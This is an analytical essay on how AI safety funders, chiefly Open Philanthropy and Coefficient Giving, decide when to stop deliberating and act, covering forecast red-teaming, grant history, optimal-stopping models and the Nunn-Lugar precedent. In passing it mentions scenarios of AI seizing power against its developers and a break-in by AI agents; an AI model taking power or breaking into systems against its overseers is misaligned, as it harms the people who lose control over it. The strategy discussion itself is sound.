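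That is weak support for red-teaming. Analysts who choose these methods may be more careful to begin with, and a paper can consider many outcomes and still favour the wrong one. Artner and colleagues also warned that devil's advocacy can backfire. But a systematic review of a random sample of more than 2,000 studies rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. These results concern how well people analyse a problem and don't measure how many bad plans a red team would stop.

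*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checked Karnofsky's summaries of several forecasts, including Cotra's, and agreed with all of them after rounding. It also pointed out that Cotra's median ranged from 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions to 2090 under her most conservative. This was a useful check on the summaries, but it did not test the forecasts' inputs. Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set rough limits on the date. Even so, the biological anchors report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median view in 2026.

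Yudkowsky in effect served as an unofficial red team for Bio Anchors. In December 2021 he attacked its whole method and argued that its timeline estimate was too long, because if current techniques would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander thinks he was right that the estimate was too long, although no new approach came and the existing one improved faster instead. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives him more credit, because AI has recently gained a lot from computing for longer when it answers.

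In 2021, a funder who read both Cotra and Yudkowsky had no reliable way to tell which to believe. A red team could have helped by starting with the input that Cotra said she had researched least. With so little data, it probably wouldn't have found the right number, but it could have replaced her 30% estimate with a wide range. On Alexander's figures, a range from 30% to 200% would have put the date anywhere between 2033 (at 200%) and 2042 (at 30%).

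### Questions too vague to have answers

All these methods assume that a strategic question has an answer. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that many do. One of his examples is "lock-in", the idea that some set of values could gain permanent control of the future. Ngo would put most of his probability on an outcome that is a very untypical case of either yes or no. If he is right, even someone who lived through the outcome couldn't score the forecast. He has similar doubts about "AGI", "alignment" and "human power grabs". In a power grab, it may be unclear how far the people, rather than their AI systems, were responsible.

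Even "extinction" is ambiguous in some cases, such as if humanity survived only as computer copies of people's minds. Ngo would rather see researchers develop concepts as dependable as those of physics. Relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time, but most of the practical conclusions of Newton's mechanics still held.

A strategy researcher who answered him agreed that "lock-in" needs better concepts but thought he gave too much weight to marginal cases. In most accounts of an AI catastrophe, everyone literally dies. It is also quite possible that AI obeys people who seize power, or that it seizes power against its developers' wishes. These two scenarios need different safeguards, so the distinction is useful even if some cases would be mixed. The researcher thought people can identify a new danger with ordinary words, although they may need new concepts to solve it.

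The dispute over Cotra's forecast gives Ngo some support, since the forecast looks about twenty years too late if the question is AGI but may not be wrong at all by her own definition. Funders could test whether a term is clear before paying for research on it. For lock-in, they could write twenty short descriptions of possible futures and ask several strategists, separately, which ones qualify. If the strategists agree on most of them, the question is clear enough to study.

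The two also disagreed about why the sign of AI safety work is so hard to determine. Ngo thought people keep missing crucial considerations because their concepts are weak. The other researcher blamed the chaos of social and political processes, and doubted that strategy research alone could remove the uncertainty, which might take something like the ability to run many simulations of societies like ours. Ngo replied that the movements of the planets also seemed arbitrary until people understood Kepler's laws, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. Kepler, however, could check his theory against years of recorded observations of the planets.

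## What happened when a large funder waited for clarity

Open Philanthropy had no such records to consult when it began funding AI safety in 2015. It had a lot of money and little idea which goals in AI governance were worth reaching. Its actions over the next decade are probably the best evidence on whether funding follows strategic findings, and on what a funder loses by waiting for them. Most of the account comes from its own staff, who have been fairly open about their mistakes.

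### Paying for people and knowledge

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave an example of the kind of success it hoped for. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for research on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill the same year. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. But hardly anyone doubted that securing loose warheads would be good, so the researchers, unlike Muehlhauser, only had to find a plan that would work.

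For AI, the funder mostly paid for scholarships and career advice, training for officials, and research on how the technology might develop. Its grantees included GovAI, CSET and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff. It also backed the few goals that Muehlhauser already thought were good, such as better methods for making sure advanced systems are safe. He believed some existing governance work had helped, though probably very little in each case and usually with some doubt about whether the effect was positive.

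In July 2021 Muehlhauser explained why the money was still moving more slowly than he wanted. He described three bottlenecks:

- Only a few thousand people worldwide gave priority to the long-term future, and far fewer had the skills for AI governance.
- Nobody had enough strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were worth the money, or even which would do more good than harm.
- It was hard to design research that would provide this clarity if the researchers didn't already think about AI in terms of the long-term future.

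These problems reinforced one another. With clear goals, he could have paid people who pursued them for their own reasons, and the shortage of like-minded people would have mattered less. But finding clear goals took research that few others could do.

Muehlhauser wrote more bluntly in an EA Forum comment that whenever he examined an AI project, he concluded it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he ended up doing "almost entirely 'meta' things" such as building knowledge and talent. One person replied that most people in AI governance were probably more optimistic. Another asked whether he had made the same estimate for the meta work.

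That was a good question, because the effect of training people depends on what they do afterwards. An early grant of $250,000 in 2019 went to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that MATS reports over 80% of its alumni working full time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies. Someone who thinks those companies are making the world more dangerous could also doubt that the training does more good than harm.

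Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that the organisations his team supported often promoted different and sometimes almost opposite policies. Funding both sides is a reasonable way to let ideas compete, but some of the organisations' efforts probably cancel out, as the two donors' do in Greaves's example.

### The grant to OpenAI

The funder sometimes went beyond research and training. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. For comparison, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical safety grants for most of 2024.

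People still dispute whether the grant did good. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, a reader called it "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and intensify the competition that many safety researchers fear. But OpenAI's rise may have had little to do with the grant, because its rich founders could probably have replaced the money. If so, the grant's main effect was the board seat, and whether it did good depends on what Karnofsky persuaded OpenAI to do or not to do. Coefficient Giving could help settle this by publishing what he tried to change and what happened.

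The grant also suggests that Open Philanthropy was not always cautious. It made one of its boldest early bets on an AI company while holding back from most policy goals. Rozendal's distinction between observing a system and changing it could justify a seat on the board, since a director learns a lot from inside, but it doesn't justify the $30 million, which also helped OpenAI grow.

### Twelve goals without drafts

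By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to list goals. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) included licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of powerful chips, independent safety tests, compulsory incident reports and emergency power switches for data centres. He stressed that these were personal opinions and that any of the twelve could still turn out to be harmful.

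He did not attribute the change to a strategic discovery. Less than five months after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that "much has changed", citing recent advances in AI and a survey in which half of the experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. He published the list because many people had been asking him for policy ideas.

As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve proposals in enough detail for a government to adopt it straight away. This is the clearest sign that waiting hurt governance work, because Berger saw more political appetite for AI safety in 2023, when the proposals weren't ready, than in 2024. Doubt about whether they would help or harm was not a good reason to leave them undrafted, because a funder can pay for detailed drafts of all twelve without deciding which to promote. But it's uncertain how much the drafts would have achieved.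 The Senate's forums on AI in 2023 led to no meaningful legislation the next year, and opposition to safety rules was growing.

Muehlhauser also gave a rare documented example of analysis reversing someone's view of a policy. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. Recent analyses had led him to weakly expect that the subsidies would do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. If his employer had campaigned for the subsidies in 2022, it would have been promoting a policy he weakly opposed by 2023.

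He didn't say whether any grant had changed as a result. He was also unsure about admitting more skilled immigrants, who might speed up AI more in the United States than elsewhere. In 2024 another team at the same funder was supporting high-skilled immigration to encourage innovation, according to Berger. The funder would therefore have had to weigh even a clear finding about AI against its other aims.

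### From $46 million to a billion

In March 2025 Berger wrote that the funder had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and had moved too slowly. He attributed this mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought the organisation had been slow to recognise that better AI was making such research more productive.

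Hiring was a serious problem. Cotra began making technical grants in November 2022 and for a time was the only person whose main job was to fund that research. She moved to other work in 2024, and a search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed. A lack of money hardly explains the delay, since *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* puts the organisation's giving across all causes at over $750 million a year.

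The figures then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the CEO's letter and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from later in 2026 that covers a wider category.

| Giving on AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | No figure given |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

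If the first row is part of the second, technical research more than tripled in 2025, while everything else in the category grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022) had extended the trend up to 2022 in a straight line and projected $105 million for all AI grants in 2025, less than a third of what the funder gave in the wider category alone.

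Berger's regret was about technical research, while Muehlhauser lacked clarity mostly about governance, so their accounts don't show that the funder waited for strategic clarity and later regretted it. Disappointing results can also make a funder doubt how much good its grants do, even if it is sure of their sign.

Information security, such as preventing thieves from copying an advanced model, is a better test of whether a funder spends money once it is clear that the work helps, because it looks good under most views of the future. Berger wrote that the funder recognised its importance early but was probably too slow to hire for it, and that for several years nobody was clearly in charge of it. In this case, it was fairly clear that the work would help, but that was not enough to get it staffed promptly.

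Spending on governance is harder to track. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a yearly total, and its public database generally leaves out money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures, its main source of funds. A few grants give some idea of the scale. Open Philanthropy lists $3 million in general support for GovAI in 2023 and, in 2024, $2.5 million plus two smaller grants totaling $1 million. It also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues and develops policy, so it funds some advocacy.

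Coefficient Giving's largest recent technical grants are much larger than the governance grants it has publicised. It approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Unless it has made much larger governance grants without publicising them, most of the new money has gone to technical work, whose sign its staff doubted less.

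### What released the money

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving faster. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and new donors may soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same grant in two years.

A funder can be right to hurry for either reason and still not know which policies do good, including whether tighter regulation would help.

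Research played a part, though little of it was strategy research. In the Coefficient Giving letter, Berger described how measurements had weakened his habit of expecting AI progress to slow down. The measurements included Epoch AI's capabilities index and estimates by METR, a research group, of how long a task AI can complete. They are close to the factual data Max wanted instead of more theory. Berger also admitted that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Some of them were strategists, so the field deserves some credit for the urgency.

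Events and the supply of money seem to have mattered more than progress on strategic questions. The March 2026 letter warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Probably no one settled a big strategic question in those two months. But Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and the post opens with that announcement. In August the funder committed $352 million in a single month, slightly more than in all of 2025.

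Other donors are increasing their giving too. *AI safety funder bulletin* expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, Macroscopic from $30 million to $100 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Several funders are unlikely to have reached strategic clarity independently in the same year. The wealth AI has created and alarm about its progress are simpler explanations.

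Meanwhile, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, some of the funder's longest-serving staff on big-picture AI questions, all left in 2025. Coefficient Giving now feels a growing need for researchers who can turn outside work into plans for grants. Berger gave the example of a good theoretical paper on how to use AI labour for safety, which he thought was still a long way from a funding plan. Convergence calls this missing step tactics research. Berger's example suggests that more strategy papers may not make a funder spend its money any faster.

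The funder now approves grants with less discussion. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval makes sense for technical research that is unlikely to backfire. Approving a campaign to change the law this quickly would be riskier, because fewer people would have a chance to notice a reason not to fund it.

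### Funders that moved faster

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that is now closing, offers some comparison. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, and that many good organisations and people got their first money from it. The average grant was about $43,000. Grants of that size are usually closer to Open Philanthropy's early field-building than to a campaign for a law, so we can't tell from the fund's record what earlier policy work would have achieved.

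The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025 by a quicker method. According to a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* by someone who has sometimes helped choose its grants, the fund hires people from the community for a month or two. They use common sense to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving should copy this method if it works, but if grantmaking is too hard to do this way, the smaller fund may be doing harm.

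Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want more varied donors, its next project may be worth less than other grants, or it may be waiting for someone to assess it. Coefficient Giving's staff also have private information that makes them doubt some of the groups the smaller fund supports. New staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. The funder had closed an open call for proposals to make room for that work.

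The reply is reasonable, but it concedes that some good groups wait only because nobody has time to assess them. The post estimates that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would usually sit unused for another year without the hire. By that account, the funder is still delaying grants in 2026, now because it lacks staff.

Favaloro, who took over the technical grants from Cotra, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to start. If such projects were scarce, a bigger budget in 2024 would have bought less than Berger's regret suggests, unless the funder had also helped to start new organisations.

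### What the wait cost

A late start matters most for things that grow. If a training programme doubles in size every year, starting it a year late leaves it half as big as it would have been at every later date, including when transformative AI arrives. MATS began with five fellows and now trains about 100 in each cohort, several times a year. Redwood, which the funder helped to get started, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. Berger said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the early AI bets had "aged really well". He is judging his own organisation, but waiting would have damaged its field-building more than any other part of its record.

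The grant example gives a crude estimate for governance. Muehlhauser's list came out eight years after the funder began work on AI. If every year counts equally, that wait took up 23% of the time before transformative AI if it arrives in 2050 (the median date in Cotra's 2020 forecast) and 53% if it arrives in 2030. The break-even point in the example was also about 23%, so the wait was barely justified on the 2020 forecast but looks much too long if transformative AI arrives in 2030.

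That estimate probably overstates the harm of waiting. Governments had little interest in transformative AI before ChatGPT, so the early years offered fewer chances than the later ones, and the funder was paying for people and research throughout. If it hadn't waited, it might have campaigned for a policy it later opposed, as could have happened with the chip subsidies. In an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review, the funder says it now puts less weight on whether a problem looks solvable, because opportunities open and close unexpectedly.

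Researchers could make a better estimate by finding out when someone first proposed each of the twelve ideas, when the first detailed draft appeared, and whether any official asked for one before it existed. If congressional staff wanted a licensing bill in 2023 and nobody had written one, waiting lost a real opportunity. If they had a draft and dropped it for political reasons, money in 2019 would have made little difference. Muehlhauser could also mark which of the ideas he no longer supports. If he still supports all of them, he could probably have promoted them sooner, but if he has dropped four or five, the caution may have been justified.

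Coefficient Giving could ask the technical research groups that received their first grant in 2025 what they were doing two years earlier. Evidence that they were already working together and looking for money would support Berger's regret. If most formed only after the funder announced its call for proposals, Favaloro's team was right that few were ready, and the real delay was in encouraging people to start.

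## When to stop deliberating

A funder has to decide whether to study for another month, though it may not learn until years later what it lost by waiting. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Information arrives over time, but the funder loses something with each moment it waits, and the task is to choose the best time to stop and act.

The grant example gives a simple rule. Making the grant now is worth 20 units, and making it only if it would do good is worth 40. The study took a fixed amount of time, and that delay destroyed a fraction d of the value, but researchers could find the answer in any week. Let λ be the yearly rate at which they settle the sign, so the chance of an answer in the next week is about λ/52. Let h be the fraction of the value that a year's delay destroys.

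If the funder waits one more week, it has a λ/52 chance of gaining 20 units, the difference between 40 and 20. It also loses h/52 of the 20 units it could have had by acting. It should therefore continue while:

λ × (40 − 20) > h × 20

With these payoffs the twenties cancel, so the funder should study while λ is greater than h, then act on its best guess.

Research often slows down as people use up the easier lines of enquiry. Suppose λ is 0.6 in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The funder should stop after two years if h is 0.2, or after one year if h is 0.4. The table gives the expected value of different plans, assuming the funder acts early if the answer arrives early.

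| Plan | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Study for up to one year | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Study for up to two years | 26.2 | 22.0 |
| Study for up to three years | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| Never act without an answer | 23.0 | 19.6 |

The last row assumes that λ keeps halving every year, which leaves a 30% chance that the answer never comes. A funder that studies for a year too long loses about half a unit or less. Stopping a year too early loses 0.7 units at h = 0.2 and 2.5 units at h = 0.4, where it means not studying at all. Waiting for certainty loses about three units, which at h = 0.4 is worse than not studying.

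The rule looks only one week ahead, which would normally be short-sighted. It works here because λ only falls and h stays the same, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that looking one step ahead is the best rule for such problems, which are called monotone. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the idea to Chow and Robbins in 1961.

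The rule can fail if research speeds up. Suppose h is 0.2 and λ rises from 0.1 this year to 0.8 next year, perhaps because better AI tools will arrive. Following the rule means acting now for 20 units, but studying for both years is worth 23.9. This argument for punting depends on the forecast that research will speed up.

### What the rule assumes

The most important assumption behind the stopping rule is that research and action can't happen at the same time. If grantees can act while researchers study, as in the earlier example of fifty grants, nobody has to wait and there is no need to decide when to stop studying. The rule is for actions that people can't sensibly begin in part, such as passing a national law, and for individuals who can do only one job at a time.

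The rule also assumes that the answer arrives all at once and is certainly right, that a late grant does less harm as well as less good, and that research costs nothing.

How long to study depends heavily on how good the best guess already is. If acting now is worth A units, the funder should continue studying while λ × (40 − A) is greater than h × A. For a grant with a 5% chance of harm, A is 35, so research is worth the wait only if λ is more than seven times h. For a grant with a 30% chance of harm, A is 10, and λ only has to be more than a third of h.

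When the chance of harm reaches 40%, acting now is worth nothing, so delay loses nothing, and under the rule the funder would never stop deliberating. Many AI policies may be close to this point, since Karnofsky put the odds that a given project helps at worse than 51/49. For such a policy, the funder should stop when the researchers could do more good on another question, and then drop the policy.

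Nobody knows λ in advance, but a long search without an answer is evidence that λ is low. Suppose a funder's initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 a year. After t years without an answer, the mean should fall to 1/(1 + t). The funder should then stop searching after four years if h = 0.2, or after a year and a half if h = 0.4. Muehlhauser published his question about tighter regulation in 2020, and six years without an answer would put the mean at about 0.14. This estimate is crude, because few people worked on the question full time and the world changed in the meantime, but it suggests that an answer next year is unlikely.

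### Published models of timing

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared kinds of work by when they do the most good. He thought people have trouble seeing far ahead. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was more pressing, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. That is a reason to do specific research late. Other work, such as correcting a wrong course, learning skills and recruiting people, is better done early because its benefits last or grow. Strategy research is a kind of course correction, so it is also better done early.

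Ord guessed, without equations behind the figures, that specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while improving the direction of the field early might be worth ten times as much. He wanted more work on direction, skills and growth "over the next decade", and then a shift in emphasis to specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule the balance should already have shifted towards direct work.

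He added one correction, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each hour of direct work will matter more. People should therefore hedge by doing some direct work sooner than they otherwise would.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred years away. He warns against waiting for this uncertainty to shrink, because it probably won't until transformative AI is close, when only crude responses will be left. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept the same median but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He argues that governments should hedge against an early arrival, as Coefficient Giving does with a team that plans for short timelines.

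Ord also thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

The same figure implies an h of only about 0.045 a year. If λ halves every year from 0.6, a funder with Ord's timelines should study for four years instead of two. But opportunities can close long before transformative AI arrives. A legislature may pass a law or a company may commit to a design, and either possibility would raise h for the question a funder is studying.

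Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a fuller model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder holds all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to save and how much to spend. Spending goes either to research, which includes technical knowledge and trained staff, or to influence over how companies build AI. More of each makes a good outcome more likely.

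Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year; the actual rate was at most 3%. The highest figure assumed a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. With the same problem and a median date of 2050, the best rate was about 5% to 7%. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* never produced a best rate above 5% a year, even on aggressive timelines.

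The results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His estimate of one input, the size of the fortune, started from about $32 billion committed to effective altruism. Of that, $17 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks.

For someone unsure of the sign, a larger gap is the model's assumption that money spent on influence may be wasted but never makes the outcome worse. Cook and Corlouer give a good reason not to hoard money, but a funder who agrees with them still has to find out which kinds of influence would help.

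The closest match to the stopping rule λ = h comes from work on when to launch superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder that has the same condition. In that model, the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background danger, meaning the other risks people face while they wait.

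In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and slow progress makes waiting pointless. Similarly, a funder with excellent strategy researchers gets its answer quickly, and a funder with poor ones should stop quickly. Studying is worth continuing longest when progress is moderate. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, for whom delay means more deaths from disease and old age. His earlier work showed that very long delays could be justified if future generations count too.

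### Why short timelines cut both ways

If each remaining year matters equally, h is 0.05 with twenty years left and 0.2 with five, so research on the shorter timeline has to be four times as productive to justify waiting.

But mistakes are harder to correct when little time remains. Suppose people could repair half the harm from a bad grant if they had twenty years, and none of it if they had five. With twenty years, acting now is worth 30 units and knowing the sign would add 10, so the funder should study while λ exceeds 3h, or 0.15. With five years, acting now is worth 20 units and the threshold is 0.2. The threshold therefore rises by a third rather than fourfold.

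The result could even reverse. If people could repair 90% of the harm in twenty years, acting now would be worth 38 units and the threshold would be 0.95. A funder with twenty years left should then act almost immediately and fix its mistakes later, while a funder with five years left has more reason to check first. People who say short timelines leave no time for strategy research are assuming that mistakes are about equally hard to undo on any timeline.

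How much good people can do on short timelines also depends on their skills, money and goals. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who already have the relevant skills can probably do the most good on shorter timelines, because fewer people are working to prevent an AI takeover and the risk of one is higher. Funders can probably do the most good if full automation comes around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Work on making the future better, as opposed to preventing a takeover, probably does the most good if full automation takes more than ten years.

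Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, and their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for 2035 than for 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The researchers' ratios are similar, but their underlying estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and Forethought says that repeating the exercise on another day could have reversed the order.

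If Forethought is roughly right, an experienced safety researcher loses more than a foundation does by spending another year deciding what to do. So advice to stop deliberating should depend on who is asking, and a foundation could reasonably keep studying a question that its grantees should already have stopped studying.

### How deliberation becomes endless

Each extension of a study can look worthwhile even when the series as a whole is a mistake. Suppose a fifth of the value disappears each year, and researchers sincerely expect an answer in twelve months. Acting now is worth 20 units and waiting is worth 40 × 0.8 = 32, so the funder waits. The year ends without an answer, and the researchers again expect one in twelve months. Acting is now worth 16 and waiting 25.6, so the funder waits again. It also waits in the third year, when acting is worth 12.8 and waiting 20.5, and in the fourth,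 when acting is worth 10.2 and waiting 16.4.

This time the funder gets its answer, but it ends up with 16.4 units, less than the 20 it could have had four years earlier. It had expected a gain of 60% from every extension.

The funder was right to ignore the value it had already lost, since no decision could bring it back. But it should not have kept accepting the same forecast after each missed date. Three misses in a row should have made it doubt that the fourth year would be different.

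The loss is also easy to overlook when deliberation is split into short studies. At h = 0.2, delaying two weeks for a study loses less than 1% of the value, but twenty-six such studies in a row lose almost a fifth. There is always a reason for another study because, as in Bostrom's deliberation ladders, one more consideration might reverse the verdict. The researchers may well be sincere, but they also have an incentive to continue, since they keep their jobs as long as the question stays open.

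### Deadlines, shares and triggers

A deadline is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't have to be precise. In the table, a two-year limit is best at h = 0.2 and a one-year limit at h = 0.4, but a funder who picks the wrong one of the two loses less than one unit. In the example of the slipping forecasts, a one-year deadline would have limited the loss to 4 units, however long the answer took.

A deadline needs a default action for the funder to take if the question is still open when time runs out. For a grant worth 20 units, the default is to make the grant. For a policy with even odds of helping or harming, it is to leave the policy alone and support something else. Without a default, the funder will most likely extend the deadline. An extension is sometimes right, for instance if new data will arrive a month later, so the funder could allow one if the researchers can name what has changed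 since the start.

A fixed research share, such as a tenth of the budget every year, suits a funder with many separate actions. It keeps research and action from crowding each other out, even in a busy year. But a constant share never forces the funder to check whether λ has collapsed. Ord's argument implies that the share should start high and fall. Cook and Corlouer's best plans divided spending about equally between research and influence, but most of that research is technical, so the result gives little guidance on how much strategy research to fund. A fixed share also can't determine whether to back a single law that would be hard to repeal.

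A trigger is an agreement to act when a particular event occurs. Cook and Corlouer tested one version, a "fire alarm" that goes off shortly before artificial general intelligence arrives. If the funder could then spend 10% of its money in six months, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a full year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Both gains depend on the alarm always being right about the date.

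A real alarm would probably be less clear. Ord compares the approach of advanced AI to hikers walking up into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, and they can't agree on when they entered it, though they later agree that they are above it. Triggers therefore need to be measurable events, such as a model passing a specified test. The people who agree on a trigger also need to prepare the response beforehand, because a trigger that only starts a new study would lose the time it was meant to save.

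Triggers can also be used when the sign of a policy is uncertain. A funder could agree to support an American slowdown if Chinese developers slow down after the next American delay, and to drop the idea if they speed up. This works only if such a delay happens and people can tell what caused the Chinese response. For a decision about one law, it would make sense to combine the two methods by studying for a fixed period, then following the default, and reopening the question only if one of a few named events occurs.

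### Six months on Soviet warheads

The study of Soviet nuclear security that Open Philanthropy cited as a model shows how quickly research can lead to action. In 1991 Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard spent six months examining what would happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'" quotes their conclusion that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length". About 15,000 weapons needed dismantling, and the Soviets could manage 2,000 a year without American help.

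In mid-November Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a similar $1 billion proposal, which included humanitarian aid, because many members of Congress opposed sending money abroad. Six days later Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and their staff began drafting a new bill with him the same day. Two days after that he repeated the briefing for 16 senators. The Senate soon approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December.

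Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, examined how much credit the research deserves. Several senators who had opposed the first proposal voted for the second, and Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate. But the second proposal was also half the size, dealt with weapons rather than food, and had a Republican sponsor. Nunn had been worried about the weapons since visiting Moscow in August, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar plan. Soskis thinks a comparable law might have passed without the study, though almost certainly later.

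According to *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, the officials who ran the Soviet weapons complex also pressed the case, making a lobbying visit before the vote. One expert Soskis cites said nothing would have happened without Russian involvement. Congress was also about to adjourn for the year, so the senators had a deadline they couldn't extend.

The thinking took longer than six months. The Carnegie Corporation had paid for research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million, much of which went into related policy work. Carter's team could answer quickly because the field already had its concepts and experts. In the stopping rule's terms, years of earlier work had made λ high by the time h rose.

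The researchers also had an easier question than Muehlhauser's because there was little doubt about whether the law would help or harm, although a later Cato Institute briefing called it a wasteful and dangerous illusion. Someone studying American AI regulation for six months would start without agreement on whether it would help or harm, and a vivid briefing could win votes for a harmful bill as easily as for a good one.

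An AI funder could copy Carnegie's preparation. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, was able to arrange the meeting between Carter and the senators because Carnegie had been bringing scholars and members of Congress together for years. A former member of Carter's team said that without those relationships the research and the legislation might never have connected.
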